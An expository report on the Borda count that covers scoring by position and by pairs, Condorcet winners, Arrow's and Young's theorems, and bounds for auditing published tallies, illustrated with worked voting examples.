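# The Borda count as a way to combine rankings: score bounds, axioms, utilities and voter budgets

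## How a Borda count is carried out

The Borda count combines many rankings of the same candidates into one. Each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate below it on the list. The candidates' total points across all voters determine the combined ranking. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer who presented it to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770. Slovenia uses it today to elect two ethnic-minority members of its National Assembly, and many private organisations and competitions use some version of it. The candidates can also be policies or proposals. Borda ended *On elections by ballot* by remarking that a society's deliberations are elections among opinions.

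### Rankings, profiles and social welfare functions

In this report, a ranking lists every candidate from most to least preferred, with no ties. The rankings of all the voters together form a profile. The number of voters is n, and the number of candidates is m.

A ranking records only the order of a voter's preferences. A voter who adores A and can barely tolerate B submits the same ballot as one who only slightly prefers A. Any rule that works from rankings therefore has no direct information about strength of preference, though it may be designed to infer some.

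A social welfare function, a concept the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in 1950, is a rule that turns every possible profile into one ranking of all the candidates, possibly with ties. It has to cover every possible profile because a group normally chooses its rule before it knows what the ballots will look like. An ordinary election only has to name a winner. According to Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, Arrow thought of the rest of the ranking as a contingency plan in case the group's first choice proves impossible. The Borda count is a social welfare function, and a group that only wants a winner can use just the top of the ranking.

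### Counting by position

Take five voters and three candidates.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |

With m candidates, first place is worth m−1 points, second place m−2, and so on down to 0 for last place. Here the values are 2, 1 and 0, which gives these Borda scores:

- A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

The social ranking is B, A, C. Each ballot gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, so five ballots give 15, and the average score over the three candidates is 5. With n voters and m candidates, each ballot gives m(m−1)/2 points. The average score is therefore n(m−1)/2 however the voters rank the candidates, and the winner always scores at least that much.

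Borda gave m points for first place and 1 for last, as does Maskin, rather than counting from m−1 down to 0. This adds one point per ballot to every candidate, so each total is higher by n and the order stays the same. Borda's example has 21 voters and three candidates, with totals of 37, 42 and 47. Subtracting 21 from each gives 16, 21 and 26 on the scale from 2 to 0. If two tallies of the same election differ, the reason may therefore be the scale rather than a mistake. The conversion is this simple only when every voter ranks every candidate.

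Borda argued that the steps between places should be equal because a ballot gives only the order of the candidates. Suppose a voter ranks A first, B second and C third. The voter might judge B's merit to be anywhere between A's and C's, and the ballot gives no reason to put it nearer to one than to the other. Borda therefore counted the gap between A and B as equal to the gap between B and C. He then argued that, since the voters are equals, a given place must be worth the same on every ballot.

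This argument from ignorance gives no evidence that the gaps are equal, and on many ballots they surely aren't. But equal steps can also be justified without any assumption about merit.

### Counting by pairs

The table below compares candidates in pairs instead of by points. Each cell holds the number of voters who rank the row's candidate above the column's candidate.

| | over A | over B | over C | Row total |
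|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The row totals always equal the Borda scores. A candidate in position k on a ballot gets m−k points, one for each candidate ranked below it, so each point corresponds to one voter preferring this candidate to one particular rival. Adding points by position counts these preferences ballot by ballot, while the table counts the same preferences rival by rival.

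Borda proved this for three candidates by noting that a first place brings a candidate two votes in the pairwise contests, a second place one and a last place none. He observed that the reasoning extends to more candidates. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, calls the result "Borda's equivalence theorem". It depends on equal steps between places, because if second place were worth 1.5 points instead of 1, the score would no longer be a plain count of pairwise preferences.

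Borda recommended counting by position in practice because the number of pairs grows quickly. With m candidates there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so three candidates give 3 pairs and ten give 45. He was right for counts done by hand, but on a computer the difference hardly matters. The pairwise table is worth having anyway, because it shows who would beat whom in a two-candidate vote, which the totals don't, and gives an independent check on the addition.

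A third version of the score uses majority margins. The majority margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A candidate's centred Borda score is the sum of its margins over all its rivals.

| | against A | against B | against C | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B | −1 | – | +5 | +4 |
| C | −1 | −5 | – | −6 |

To get from one scale to the other, suppose that v of the n voters prefer x to y. Then n−v prefer y to x, and the margin is 2v−n. Summing over the m−1 rivals turns the v's into the ordinary Borda score, so that

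centred score = 2 × Borda score − n(m−1).

For B this is 2 × 7 − 10 = 4. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) uses the centred form throughout. The centred scores sum to zero because every margin appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. An average candidate scores 0, so a positive score is above average and a negative one is below. Doubling every score and subtracting the same number from each does not change their order, so the centred scores rank the candidates just as the ordinary ones do.

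### When the majority's first choice loses

B wins because the Borda count adds up the margins in the pairwise contests instead of counting wins. B loses to A by one vote and beats C by five, for a total of four. A beats both rivals, but only by one vote each, for a total of two.

So A, the first choice of three voters out of five, loses the election. Borda knew that this could happen and worked out what share of first places guarantees a win. In the worst case for a leading candidate, everyone who doesn't rank it first ranks it last, while a single rival takes all the remaining first places and comes second on the leader's own ballots. Even then the leader wins if its share of first places exceeds (m−1)/m, which is two thirds with three candidates and three quarters with four. The five-voter profile is this worst case, and A's 60 percent falls short. If one of the two dissenting voters switched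 to A, B, C, A would have 80 percent of the first places and would win by 8 points to 6. When there are at least as many candidates as voters, only unanimity guarantees a win, which Borda noted was the rule for electing the kings of Poland.

A candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and critic. In the example A is the Condorcet winner, with 3–2 victories over both B and C. The Borda count can pass over such a candidate even when nobody has a majority of first places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

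| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Here C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, D by 14 to 7 and B by 11 to 10. But B wins the Borda count with 44 points to C's 38, while A has 24 and D has 20. B and C do equally well against A, and C gets one more vote than B in their direct contest, but B wins the count because all 21 voters prefer it to D, seven more than prefer C to D.

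People have argued since the eighteenth century about whether that is a defect. In the five-voter example, the case for electing A is that most voters prefer A to B, while the case for B is that no voter ranks it below second and two of the five rank A last. Those who side with A can still use Borda scores, because some procedures eliminate low scorers, recount, and always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one.

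There may be no candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The Borda count avoids such cycles because it orders candidates by their point totals, though these can tie. Here it gives each candidate 3 points and declares a tie, which seems a fair description of this electorate.

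### Some terms for comparing rules

The Borda count is one of many scoring rules, which give fixed points for each position on a ballot and order the candidates by total points. Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, is the scoring rule with 1 point for first place and 0 for everything else. In the five-voter example it elects A by 3 to 2, but a different choice of points can elect B instead. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s and last place 0, A has 3 points and B has 2 + 3s. B therefore wins when s is greater than 1/3, as it is under the Borda count, where s is 1/2.

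Anonymity means that a rule treats all voters alike. In the example, it makes no difference which three of the five people handed in the ballots headed by A. Neutrality means that a rule treats all candidates alike. If every voter swapped the names A and B on the ballot, A would have 7 points and B would have 6, and their places in the result would swap too. Every scoring rule has both properties, so they don't distinguish the Borda count from other scoring rules. However, small details of a rule can easily remove them. For example, French electoral law breaks ties in favour of the older candidate, and a Borda count with that tie-break is not neutral.

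### Origins, and Arrow's theorem

Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and mathematician, described the rule in 1434, more than three centuries before Borda. He proposed it as a way for the princes to elect a Holy Roman Emperor by secret ballot, with 1 point for last place and m for first. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, think the rule should be named after him. As far as historians know, nobody took the idea further until Borda read his paper to the Academy on 16 June 1770. The paper was not printed until 1784, when Condorcet, the Academy's secretary, had it published. He was on poor terms with Borda and, in McLean's account, revived the paper in order to rebut it. Condorcet's counterexample, which Barnett's *The French Connection* locates in Condorcet's 1785 treatise, has 81 voters. Candidate A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, but the Borda scores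 are 109 for B, 101 for A and 33 for C. Any scoring rule that values first place above second would also put B ahead, because A has 31 first places and 39 second places and B has the reverse. In 1788 Condorcet objected that, in judging between two candidates, the method also counts how each compares with a third, and so "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgement". The Academy's successor, the Institut de France, nevertheless adopted the rule for electing its members in 1796, and kept it until Napoleon intervened in 1800.

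Condorcet's complaint became one of the conditions in the best-known result about social welfare functions. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates no social welfare function satisfies all of the following, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out in detail:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible profile.
- **Pareto principle:** if every voter prefers x to y, so does the social ranking.
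- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single voter whose strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the social order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.

Every rule for ranking three or more candidates therefore lacks at least one property that somebody will want, and the Borda count lacks independence. In the five-voter example, suppose the two voters who rank B, C, A move C to the bottom. A now beats B by 8 points to 7, even though no voter has changed how they rank A relative to B.

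## Checking a tally against the average score

A reader can catch many mistakes in a Borda count from the final points alone. Every complete ballot adds the same number of points, however it ranks the candidates, and this limits what the totals can be. These limits apply when every voter ranks all m candidates and points run from m−1 for first place to 0 for last. Incomplete ballots need different formulas, which depend on how the organisers score unranked candidates.

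### The total, the average and the highest score

Each ballot gives m(m−1)/2 points, so with n ballots

total = nm(m−1)/2 and average = n(m−1)/2.

The highest score can't be below the average, because then all the scores would be below it and their sum would be too small. It can't be above n(m−1) either, because no ballot gives a candidate more than m−1 points. So

n(m−1)/2 ≤ highest score ≤ n(m−1).

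The winner's score is therefore at most twice the average, and reaches that limit only if every voter ranks the winner first. In the five-voter example the average is 5, so the highest score must be between 5 and 10, and B has 7.

The maximum score is twice the average only if last place scores zero. On Borda's own scale, which runs from m points for first place down to 1 for last, the average is n(m+1)/2 and the maximum is nm, so with three candidates the winner can have at most 1.5 times the average. In his 21-voter example, the average is 42, the maximum is 63 and the winner has 47.

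The highest score equals the average only when all candidates tie, since if one candidate is below the average, another must be above it. The simplest way to get such a tie is to combine a ranking with its reverse. A candidate in place k on one ballot is in place m+1−k on the other, and gets (m−k) + (k−1) = m−1 points, which is the average for two ballots.

A cyclic profile, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, also produces a complete tie. For m candidates, the first ballot can be any ranking, and each further ballot moves the top candidate of the previous one to the bottom. After m ballots, every candidate has been in every place once. *The Borda dictionary* (Saari, 1990) has an example with five voters for each of the three rankings. All the candidates tie, although every majority in the cycle is 10 to 5, so a complete tie doesn't mean the voters are evenly split on any pair.

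The candidates cannot all tie if n is odd and m is even, because the average then ends in a half while every score is a whole number, so at least one candidate must score above it. With seven voters and four candidates, the average is 10.5 and the winner has at least 11. A single voter can't produce a tie either. In all other cases a complete tie is possible. When n is even, the voters can pair off with opposite rankings. When n and m are both odd, three ballots can tie all the candidates, as in the cycle above, and the remaining voters can pair off with opposite rankings.

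### When rankings carry weights

Rankings can have different weights. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, mentions a traveller who wants hotels sorted 60 percent by price and 40 percent by user rating, which amounts to an election with two weighted ballots. A ranking with weight w gives a candidate w points for every candidate ranked below it. The sum over all rankings is the candidate's weighted Borda score, written U(b, x, X) for candidate x, weights b and candidate set X.

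If the weights add up to B, the argument for the average goes through with B in place of n. The weighted scores sum to Bm(m−1)/2, so

highest weighted score ≥ B(m−1)/2.

Any single ranking also gives a lower bound on the highest weighted score. A ranking of weight w gives its top candidate (m−1)w points, and the other rankings never contribute negative points. The highest score is therefore at least (m−1)w, and the heaviest ranking gives the best such bound.

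The single-ranking bound is stronger than the average bound exactly when one ranking has more than half the total weight, because (m−1)w > (m−1)B/2 exactly when w > B/2. In a large electorate with varied opinions, no ranking comes near that share, so the average gives the better bound. But identical ballots can be pooled into one ranking. In the five-voter example, the three ABC ballots count as one ranking with weight 3, so the winner must have at least 2 × 3 = 6 points, compared with 5 from the average.

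One of Lederer's examples has five candidates and two rankings, with weights 6 and 4:

| Weight | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | D, E, A, C, B |

The average score is 10 × 4/2 = 20, and the heavier ranking guarantees that the highest score is at least 4 × 6 = 24. A scores 32 because the lighter ranking puts it third, which adds 8 points. If the lighter ranking were the reverse of the heavier one, A would get no points from it and would win with 24, so the single-ranking bound can't be improved in general. Lederer needs both bounds to prove that a version of the Borda count with budgets represents each ranking in proportion to its weight.

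### Condorcet winners are always above average

A candidate's Borda score is the number of votes it collects over all its pairwise contests. With n voters and m candidates, a Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each of its m−1 contests, so its score is greater than the average, n(m−1)/2. A procedure that removes only candidates at or below the average therefore never removes a Condorcet winner.

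Because ballots are whole, a Condorcet winner's score must exceed the average by a minimum amount. If n is odd, the winner gets at least (n+1)/2 votes against each of the m−1 other candidates, so it has at least (n+1)(m−1)/2 points. If n is even, it has at least (n+2)(m−1)/2. In the five-voter example the minimum is 6, and A scores exactly that from its two 3–2 victories.

A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses to every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. The same argument puts its score strictly below the average. The Borda winner's score is never below the average, so the winner is never a Condorcet loser. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) lists this property among the rule's good features. Plurality voting can elect a Condorcet loser. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example with 21 voters, A wins under plurality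 with 8 first places, against 7 for B and 6 for C, but loses to each of the other three candidates by 13 votes to 8.

The converse statements are false. A candidate with an above-average score need not be a Condorcet winner. In the five-voter example, B is above average with 7 points but loses to A. A below-average score does not make a candidate a Condorcet loser either. In the 21-voter example, where the average is 31.5, D comes last with 20 points but beats A, who has 24, head to head.

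In general the scores alone can't identify the Condorcet winner. Here are two sets of five ballots:

| Original profile | Alternative profile |
|---|---|
| 3 voters: A, B, C | 2 voters: A, B, C |
| 2 voters: B, C, A | 2 voters: B, A, C |
| | 1 voter: C, B, A |

Both profiles give 6 points to A, 7 to B and 2 to C. But in the alternative profile, B beats A by 3 votes to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so B is the Condorcet winner as well as the Borda winner.

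Goto and Nakada show that something similar can be done with any tally. They take a candidate x with a positive centred score and divide that score into positive margins, one over each rival. In the alternative profile, B's centred score of +4 is divided into a margin of 1 over A and 3 over C. The margins between the rivals must then give each rival its own centred score. A loses to B by 1 and needs a total of +2, so it must beat C by 3, which gives C the required −3 − 3 = −6. With more rivals, there are many ways to choose these margins, and Goto and Nakada give a formula that always works.

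The margins may be fractions or have the wrong parity, but multiplying them all by a suitable number turns them into even integers. A theorem that Débord proved in 1987 then guarantees that some set of ballots produces them. Those ballots may require a much larger electorate, with centred scores in the same proportions as before. So apart from the small correction for whole ballots, a list of scores can rule out only candidates at or below the average as Condorcet winners.

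### How far above average the winner must be

If some candidates are far from the average, the winner has to be some distance above it. Centred scores sum to zero, so the positive ones add up to half the sum of all the absolute values. Unless everyone ties, at least one candidate has a negative score, which leaves at most m−1 candidates to share the positive half. The largest of them has at least an equal share:

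largest centred score ≥ (sum of absolute centred scores) / (2(m−1)).

In the five-voter example, the centred scores are +2, +4 and −6. Their absolute values add up to 12, so the highest centred score must be at least 12/4 = 3, and B's is 4. The bound is exact when m−1 candidates tie for first place above a single loser. For example, two voters who rank the candidates ABC and BAC give centred scores of +2, +2 and −4, so the bound is 8/4 = 2, which equals the highest score.

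A single low score gives a lower bound on the winner's score. If a candidate is d ordinary points below the average, the other m−1 candidates are d points above it in total, so the winner is at least d/(m−1) above it. In the example, C is 3 points below the average of 5, so the winner has at least 6.5 points, and therefore at least 7 because the scores are whole numbers. If a full list of scores adds up correctly, the bound holds automatically and can't reveal an error. The bound is more useful when an organiser has published only the loser's score, or when someone needs a guaranteed minimum for the winner before the count is finished.

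### Which sets of scores can occur

The limits on one candidate extend to groups. Take any k of the m candidates. On one ballot they do best together by filling the top k places, for a total of (m−1) + ... + (m−k) = k(2m−k−1)/2 points. They do worst by filling the bottom k places, for 0 + 1 + ... + (k−1) = k(k−1)/2. Over n ballots, therefore,

nk(k−1)/2 ≤ points held by any k candidates ≤ nk(2m−k−1)/2.

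For k = 1, the range is 0 to n(m−1). For k = m, both ends equal the required total.

Ten candidates form more than a thousand groups, but only nine need checking. For m candidates, it is enough to sort the scores from highest to lowest and compare the sum of the top k with the upper limit, for each k from 1 to m−1. If the top k are within the limit, so is every other group of that size. The lower limits then follow from the fixed total, because a group below its lower limit would put the remaining candidates above their upper limit.

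For weighted rankings, these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, with B in place of n. This follows from a theorem Richard Rado proved in 1952. Each possible ballot can be written as a list of points, one number per candidate. With three candidates there are six lists, the orderings of 2, 1 and 0, and plotted in space they are the corners of a regular hexagon centred on (1, 1, 1). Giving the six rankings weights that add up to 1 produces a weighted average of the corners, and these averages fill the hexagon. For more candidates, the corresponding solid is called the permutahedron. A total weight of B scales it by a factor of B. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *The Geometry of Coalition Power*, use the same geometry to work out how many points a coalition of voters can move between candidates.

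Whole ballots always give whole-number scores, but they can't produce every set of whole-number scores within the limits. For example, one voter cannot give three candidates 1 point each, although those scores have the right total and satisfy every group limit. The rankings ABC and CBA, with weight 1/2 each, would give those scores.

With three candidates, every whole-number tally within the limits can occur unless there is only one ballot. With more candidates, some tallies within the limits can be impossible even with two ballots. For example, two ballots over six candidates cannot give 7, 7, 7, 3, 3, 3, although these scores add up to the required 30 and pass every group limit. The two ballots contain two 5s and two 4s. Each of these is too large for a candidate with 3 points, and any two of them add up to more than 7. They would therefore have to go to four different candidates with 7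 points, but there are only three.

Davies and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into an exact test. Suppose each point value from 0 to m−1 is written on n cards. A set of scores can come from n complete ballots exactly when the cards can be dealt, n to each candidate, so that each candidate's cards add up to its score. A candidate may receive several cards with the same value, so the dealer doesn't need to track which ballot each card belongs to.

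We can recover the ballots from such a deal by taking one card from each candidate so that every value appears once. This is always possible. Any u of the values appear on nu cards, and each candidate holds only n cards, so at least u candidates hold them. By a 1935 theorem of Philip Hall, each value can therefore be matched to a different candidate. The chosen cards form one ballot, and repeating this with the remaining cards gives the others.

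The points can also be recorded in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each point value. Each cell holds the number of ballots that give that candidate that many points, so every row and every column must sum to n, the number of ballots. *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems* (2013) puts the problem in this form. If organisers publish the table, anyone can recompute the scores from it.

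With many candidates, deciding whether given totals can occur can be hard even for two ballots. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Davies and colleagues took this result from earlier work on scheduling and used it to prove that two voters who want to manipulate a Borda election can face an equally hard problem. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) states the hardness result for points running from 0 to m−1. The examples above disprove the claim by Guo and colleagues that, for the Borda count, the group limits also determine whether whole ballots can produce given totals.

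This matters little for an audit, because a tally that breaks a group limit is certainly faulty and these limits are quick to check. The exact test is worth the effort only when there are very few ballots.

### Auditing a published tally

The checks can be done in this order:

1. Establish the number of valid ballots, the number of candidates and the points for each place. If last place is worth 1, subtract n from every score.
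2. Add up the scores and compare the sum with nm(m−1)/2. A difference that is a multiple of m(m−1)/2 suggests missing or duplicated ballots. Other differences suggest an arithmetic slip or incomplete ballots.
3. Check that every score is a whole number between 0 and n(m−1).
4. Sort the scores and compare the sum of the top k with nk(2m−k−1)/2 for each k.
5. If the organisers give first places, check each candidate separately. A candidate with f first places has at least (m−1)f points and at most (m−1)f + (m−2)(n−f).
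6. Compare the scores with any published head-to-head results. Each score must equal the candidate's pairwise votes added together, and a supposed Condorcet winner must be above average.

Some errors pass all of these checks. If a clerk misreads a ballot as a different complete ranking, valid ballots could still produce the resulting tally, so only a recount will reveal the mistake.

Suppose a club with 40 voters and five candidates publishes the following result, on the scale from 4 to 0.

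| Candidate | First places | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 33 | 150 |
| Q | 6 | 136 |
| R | 0 | 70 |
| S | 0 | 32 |
| T | 1 | 12 |

The scores add up to 400, which is the correct total for 40 ballots with 10 points each. All are whole numbers between 0 and 160, and the winner is well above the average of 80. A check of the total and the highest score would pass this tally. Adding from the top shows that something is wrong:

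| Candidates | Published points together | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| P | 150 | 160 |
| P, Q | 286 | 280 |
| P, Q, R | 356 | 360 |
| P, Q, R, S | 388 | 400 |

P and Q together have 6 more points than 40 ballots can give any two candidates. The first-place counts show that Q's score is wrong. Q gets 24 points from its 6 first places and at most 3 from each of the other 34 ballots, so its maximum is 24 + 102 = 126. P's 33 first places allow a score from 132 to 153, so its 150 is possible.

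Q therefore has at least 10 points too many, and since the total is right, other candidates must have too few. The club rechecks its ballots and finds that a clerk entered 10 of R's points in Q's row. The correct scores are 126 for Q and 80 for R, and P still wins.

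## Judging the rule by what happens when groups of voters are combined

An audit can confirm that a tally follows the Borda count, but not that the Borda count is a good rule. One way to argue that it is a good rule is to list properties a fair rule should have and prove that only the Borda count has them all. H. Peyton Young published the best-known proof of this kind in 1974. The most important property in it concerns two groups of voters who count their ballots separately and then combine them.

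### Young's four axioms

Young's theorem is about choice rules, which take a profile and return the winning candidate, or several if there is a tie. Merlin (2003) states the theorem exactly in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*: for any fixed number of candidates, the Borda count is the only choice rule that satisfies neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation.

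Neutrality again means treating all candidates alike, so if the single ballot ABC elects A, the single ballot BAC must elect B. A rule that triples A's centred score before comparing the candidates is not neutral. In the five-voter example, where three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA, tripling raises A's score from +2 to +6, above B's score of +4. With three candidates, this rule satisfies the other three axioms.

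A voting rule is consistent if, whenever two groups with no members in common share at least one winner, the winners in the combined group are exactly the candidates who won in both. For example, under the Borda count, the ballots ABC and BAC elect A and B in a tie, and the ballots ACB and CAB elect A and C. Consistency requires all four ballots together to elect A alone, and they do, with 6 points for A and 3 each for B and C. The rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise is not consistent, as a nine-voter example below shows.

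A rule is faithful if, when there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins, so a single ballot ABC elects A. A reversed Borda count, which elects the candidate with the fewest points, is not faithful, and neither is a rule that always declares a complete tie.

Cancellation means that if every pairwise contest is tied, every candidate wins. The ballots ABC and CBA split one to one on each pair, so A, B and C must all win. Plurality voting violates cancellation here because A and C have one first place each and B has none.

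Young didn't need to assume anonymity, because it follows from consistency and cancellation.

### Why only the Borda count is left

The proof begins by showing that the winners depend only on the majority margins. Let P and Q be two profiles with the same margins, and let R be Q with every ballot reversed. Every pair of candidates is tied when R is combined with either P or Q, so by cancellation every candidate wins in both cases. Now combine all three profiles. Since everyone wins in Q and R together, consistency implies that the winners are those of P. Since everyone also wins in P and R together, the winners are those of Q. P and Q therefore have the same winners. In particular, the winners don't depend on which voter cast which ballot.

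The next step is to split the margins into two parts. In *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, Zwicker (1991) does this for three candidates. He adds the margins of A over B, B over C, and C over A, and calls the sum the spin. The cyclic part of each of these margins is one third of the spin. The rest of the margin of x over y is the difference between their centred Borda scores, divided by 3. For m candidates, the divisor is m.

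The centred scores in the five-voter example are +2 for A, +4 for B and −6 for C, and the margins split as follows:

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | +1 | +5 | −1 | +5 |
| Cyclic part | +5/3 | +5/3 | +5/3 | +5 |
| Remainder | −2/3 | +10/3 | −8/3 | 0 |

A's one-vote win over B comes entirely from the cyclic part. In the remainder, B leads A by (4 − 2)/3 = 2/3.

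The spin is 5 because each ABC, BCA or CAB ballot adds 1 and each ballot with one of the other three rankings subtracts 1. Even a single ranking therefore contains a small cycle, but the remainder outweighs it, so no voter's own preferences are circular. Zwicker uses this to explain how such voters can together produce a majority cycle. When their ballots are combined, the remainders may largely cancel out while the small cycles add up.

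To finish the proof with whole ballots, take three copies of the five-voter profile. By consistency, they have the same winners as one copy. Their margins are +3, +15 and −3, in the order used in the table. Two batches of ballots, 25 in all, have the same margins when combined:

| Batch | Ballots | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 5 ABC, 5 BCA, 5 CAB | +5 | +5 | +5 |
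| Remainder | 4 ABC, 5 BAC, 1 BCA | −2 | +10 | −8 |

The cyclic batch stays the same if A is renamed B, B is renamed C and C is renamed A. By neutrality, if one candidate wins then all do, so the batch produces a complete tie. Consistency then implies that the ten remaining ballots alone decide the election.

Those ten ballots consist of four copies of the pair ABC and BAC, plus one BAC and one BCA. The last two ballots elect B, by faithfulness and consistency. In the pair ABC and BAC, swapping the names A and B changes nothing, so A and B either both win or both lose. If C won there, adding the ballots CAB and CBA, which elect C, would make C the only winner of a four-ballot profile in which every pair of candidates is tied, which violates cancellation. So A and B both win in each copy of the pair, and C loses. B is the only candidate who wins in every part, so B is the winner overall by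 consistency.

The same argument works for any other profile. With more than three candidates, cycles through all the candidates replace the three-candidate cycle.

### Full rankings and inconsistent voters

Many organisers publish a complete ranking, which Young's theorem doesn't cover. *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (Nitzan and Rubinstein, 1981) proves a version for complete rankings. In this version, each voter says which candidate is better in every pair, and these preferences can be circular, so a voter may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

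Ballots like this are normal in sport. If every team plays every other team once in each round of a tournament, the results of a round are like one voter's list of comparisons, and they often contain cycles. A candidate's score is still the number of comparisons it wins, which for a team is the number of matches won.

In this setting, consistency applies to each pair of candidates. If two groups both rank x at least as high as y, so must the combined group, and x must be strictly higher if it was strictly higher in either group. Cancellation requires all the candidates to tie in the final ranking when every pairwise contest is tied. Faithfulness no longer makes sense, because a voter with circular preferences may have no favourite. Nitzan and Rubinstein replace it with a strong form of monotonicity. If x is ranked at least as high as y, and one voter who preferred some third candidate to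 x reverses that preference, x must then be ranked strictly above y.

Only the Borda ranking satisfies these three axioms and neutrality. None of the four is redundant, since for each axiom Nitzan and Rubinstein give a rule that violates it but satisfies the other three. For example, the reversed Borda count violates only monotonicity. If all voters submit ordinary rankings, faithfulness can also be restated for full results, as Goto and Nakada do, by requiring the social ranking to match the voter's ranking when there is only one voter.

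### What consistency gives without cancellation

Consistency already rules out most voting methods. John Smith in 1973 and Young soon afterwards proved that a social welfare function is anonymous, neutral and consistent exactly when it is a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. Young proved the corresponding result for choice rules in 1975. Smith called consistency "separability", and later authors often call it "reinforcement".

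Young's proof derives the points for each place geometrically. For two candidates x and y, it uses the number of times x appears in each place on the ballots minus the number of times y does. The axioms imply that these differences determine the order of x and y. By consistency, the lists of differences that favour x form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two such lists also favours x. The lists that favour y form another convex set. A flat boundary separates the two sets, and the coefficients in its equation are the points.

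A scoring rule with a tie-break can have the odd effect of letting one voter overturn the result of a much larger group. Suppose a group ranks candidates by first places and breaks ties by second places. The ballots ABC and BCA give A and B one first place each, and B wins the tie-break because it also has a second place. A thousand copies of each ballot give the same result. But if one more voter joins these two thousand and submits ABC, A has 1,001 first places to B's 1,000 and wins.

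Continuity rules this out. It requires that if A stays at least level with B while the proportions of the different ballots approach a limit, A is also at least level with B at the limit. In the example, adding more copies alongside the extra voter brings the proportions closer to an even split. A is ahead throughout, but B is ahead when the split is exactly even. With continuity added, only scoring rules without such tie-breaks remain.

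The points could still be anything, and last place could be worth more than first. Faithfulness makes first place worth the most points, and cancellation determines the spacing. With three candidates, the ballots ABC and CBA must produce a complete tie. B gets two second places, while A gets one first and one last, so the points for second place must be exactly halfway between those for first and last. This gives Borda's equal steps without his assumption about the merits of the candidates.

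### Is cancellation a reasonable demand?

If a group is evenly split on every pair of candidates, no majority has reason to object to a tie, but the ballots may still give other reasons to favour some candidates. When the two ballots are ABC and CBA, A and C each have one first place and one last place, and B is second on both. Someone who cares most about first places would want A and C to win, and someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes would prefer B. Cancellation rules out both results because it allows only the pairwise counts to matter. Anyone who doubts that restriction has little reason to be persuaded by Young's theorem.

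There are other ways to single out a scoring rule. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, list more than forty characterisations of scoring methods. Merlin collects several that start from anonymity, neutrality and consistency and add different properties:

| Added properties | Only rule left |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness and cancellation | Borda count |
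| Continuity, and a Condorcet loser never wins | Borda count |
| Removing a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival changes nothing | Plurality |
| Continuity, and a candidate with more than half the first places always wins | Plurality |

The Condorcet-loser property is probably the better argument for the Borda count, since far more people will object to electing a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest than to breaking a perfect tie. But the property only ensures that such a candidate doesn't finish first. Merlin notes that the Borda ranking can put a Condorcet loser as high as second and a Condorcet winner as low as second from last.

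The properties that lead to plurality are also attractive, and the Borda count violates both in the five-voter example. A loses despite having a majority of first places, and would win if C, whom every voter ranks below B, dropped out. Someone who thinks a candidate like C should never affect the result can't accept the Borda count, whatever they think of cancellation. Maskin's characterisation starts from this independence problem rather than from combining groups of voters.

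### The objection from Condorcet winners

Consistency sounds harmless, but no consistent choice rule can always elect the Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, give a short proof, and nine voters are enough to show the conflict:

| Group | Ballots |
|---|---|
| First group, 6 voters | 2 ABC, 2 BCA, 2 CAB |
| Second group, 3 voters | 2 ACB, 1 CAB |

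The first group has a majority cycle and no Condorcet winner, but the rule must elect someone. Suppose A is among the winners. (If it isn't, the same argument works with the candidates renamed in the second group.) In the second group, A beats C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0, so a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must elect A alone. By consistency, A must also be the only winner when the groups combine. But among all nine voters, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so C is the Condorcet winner.

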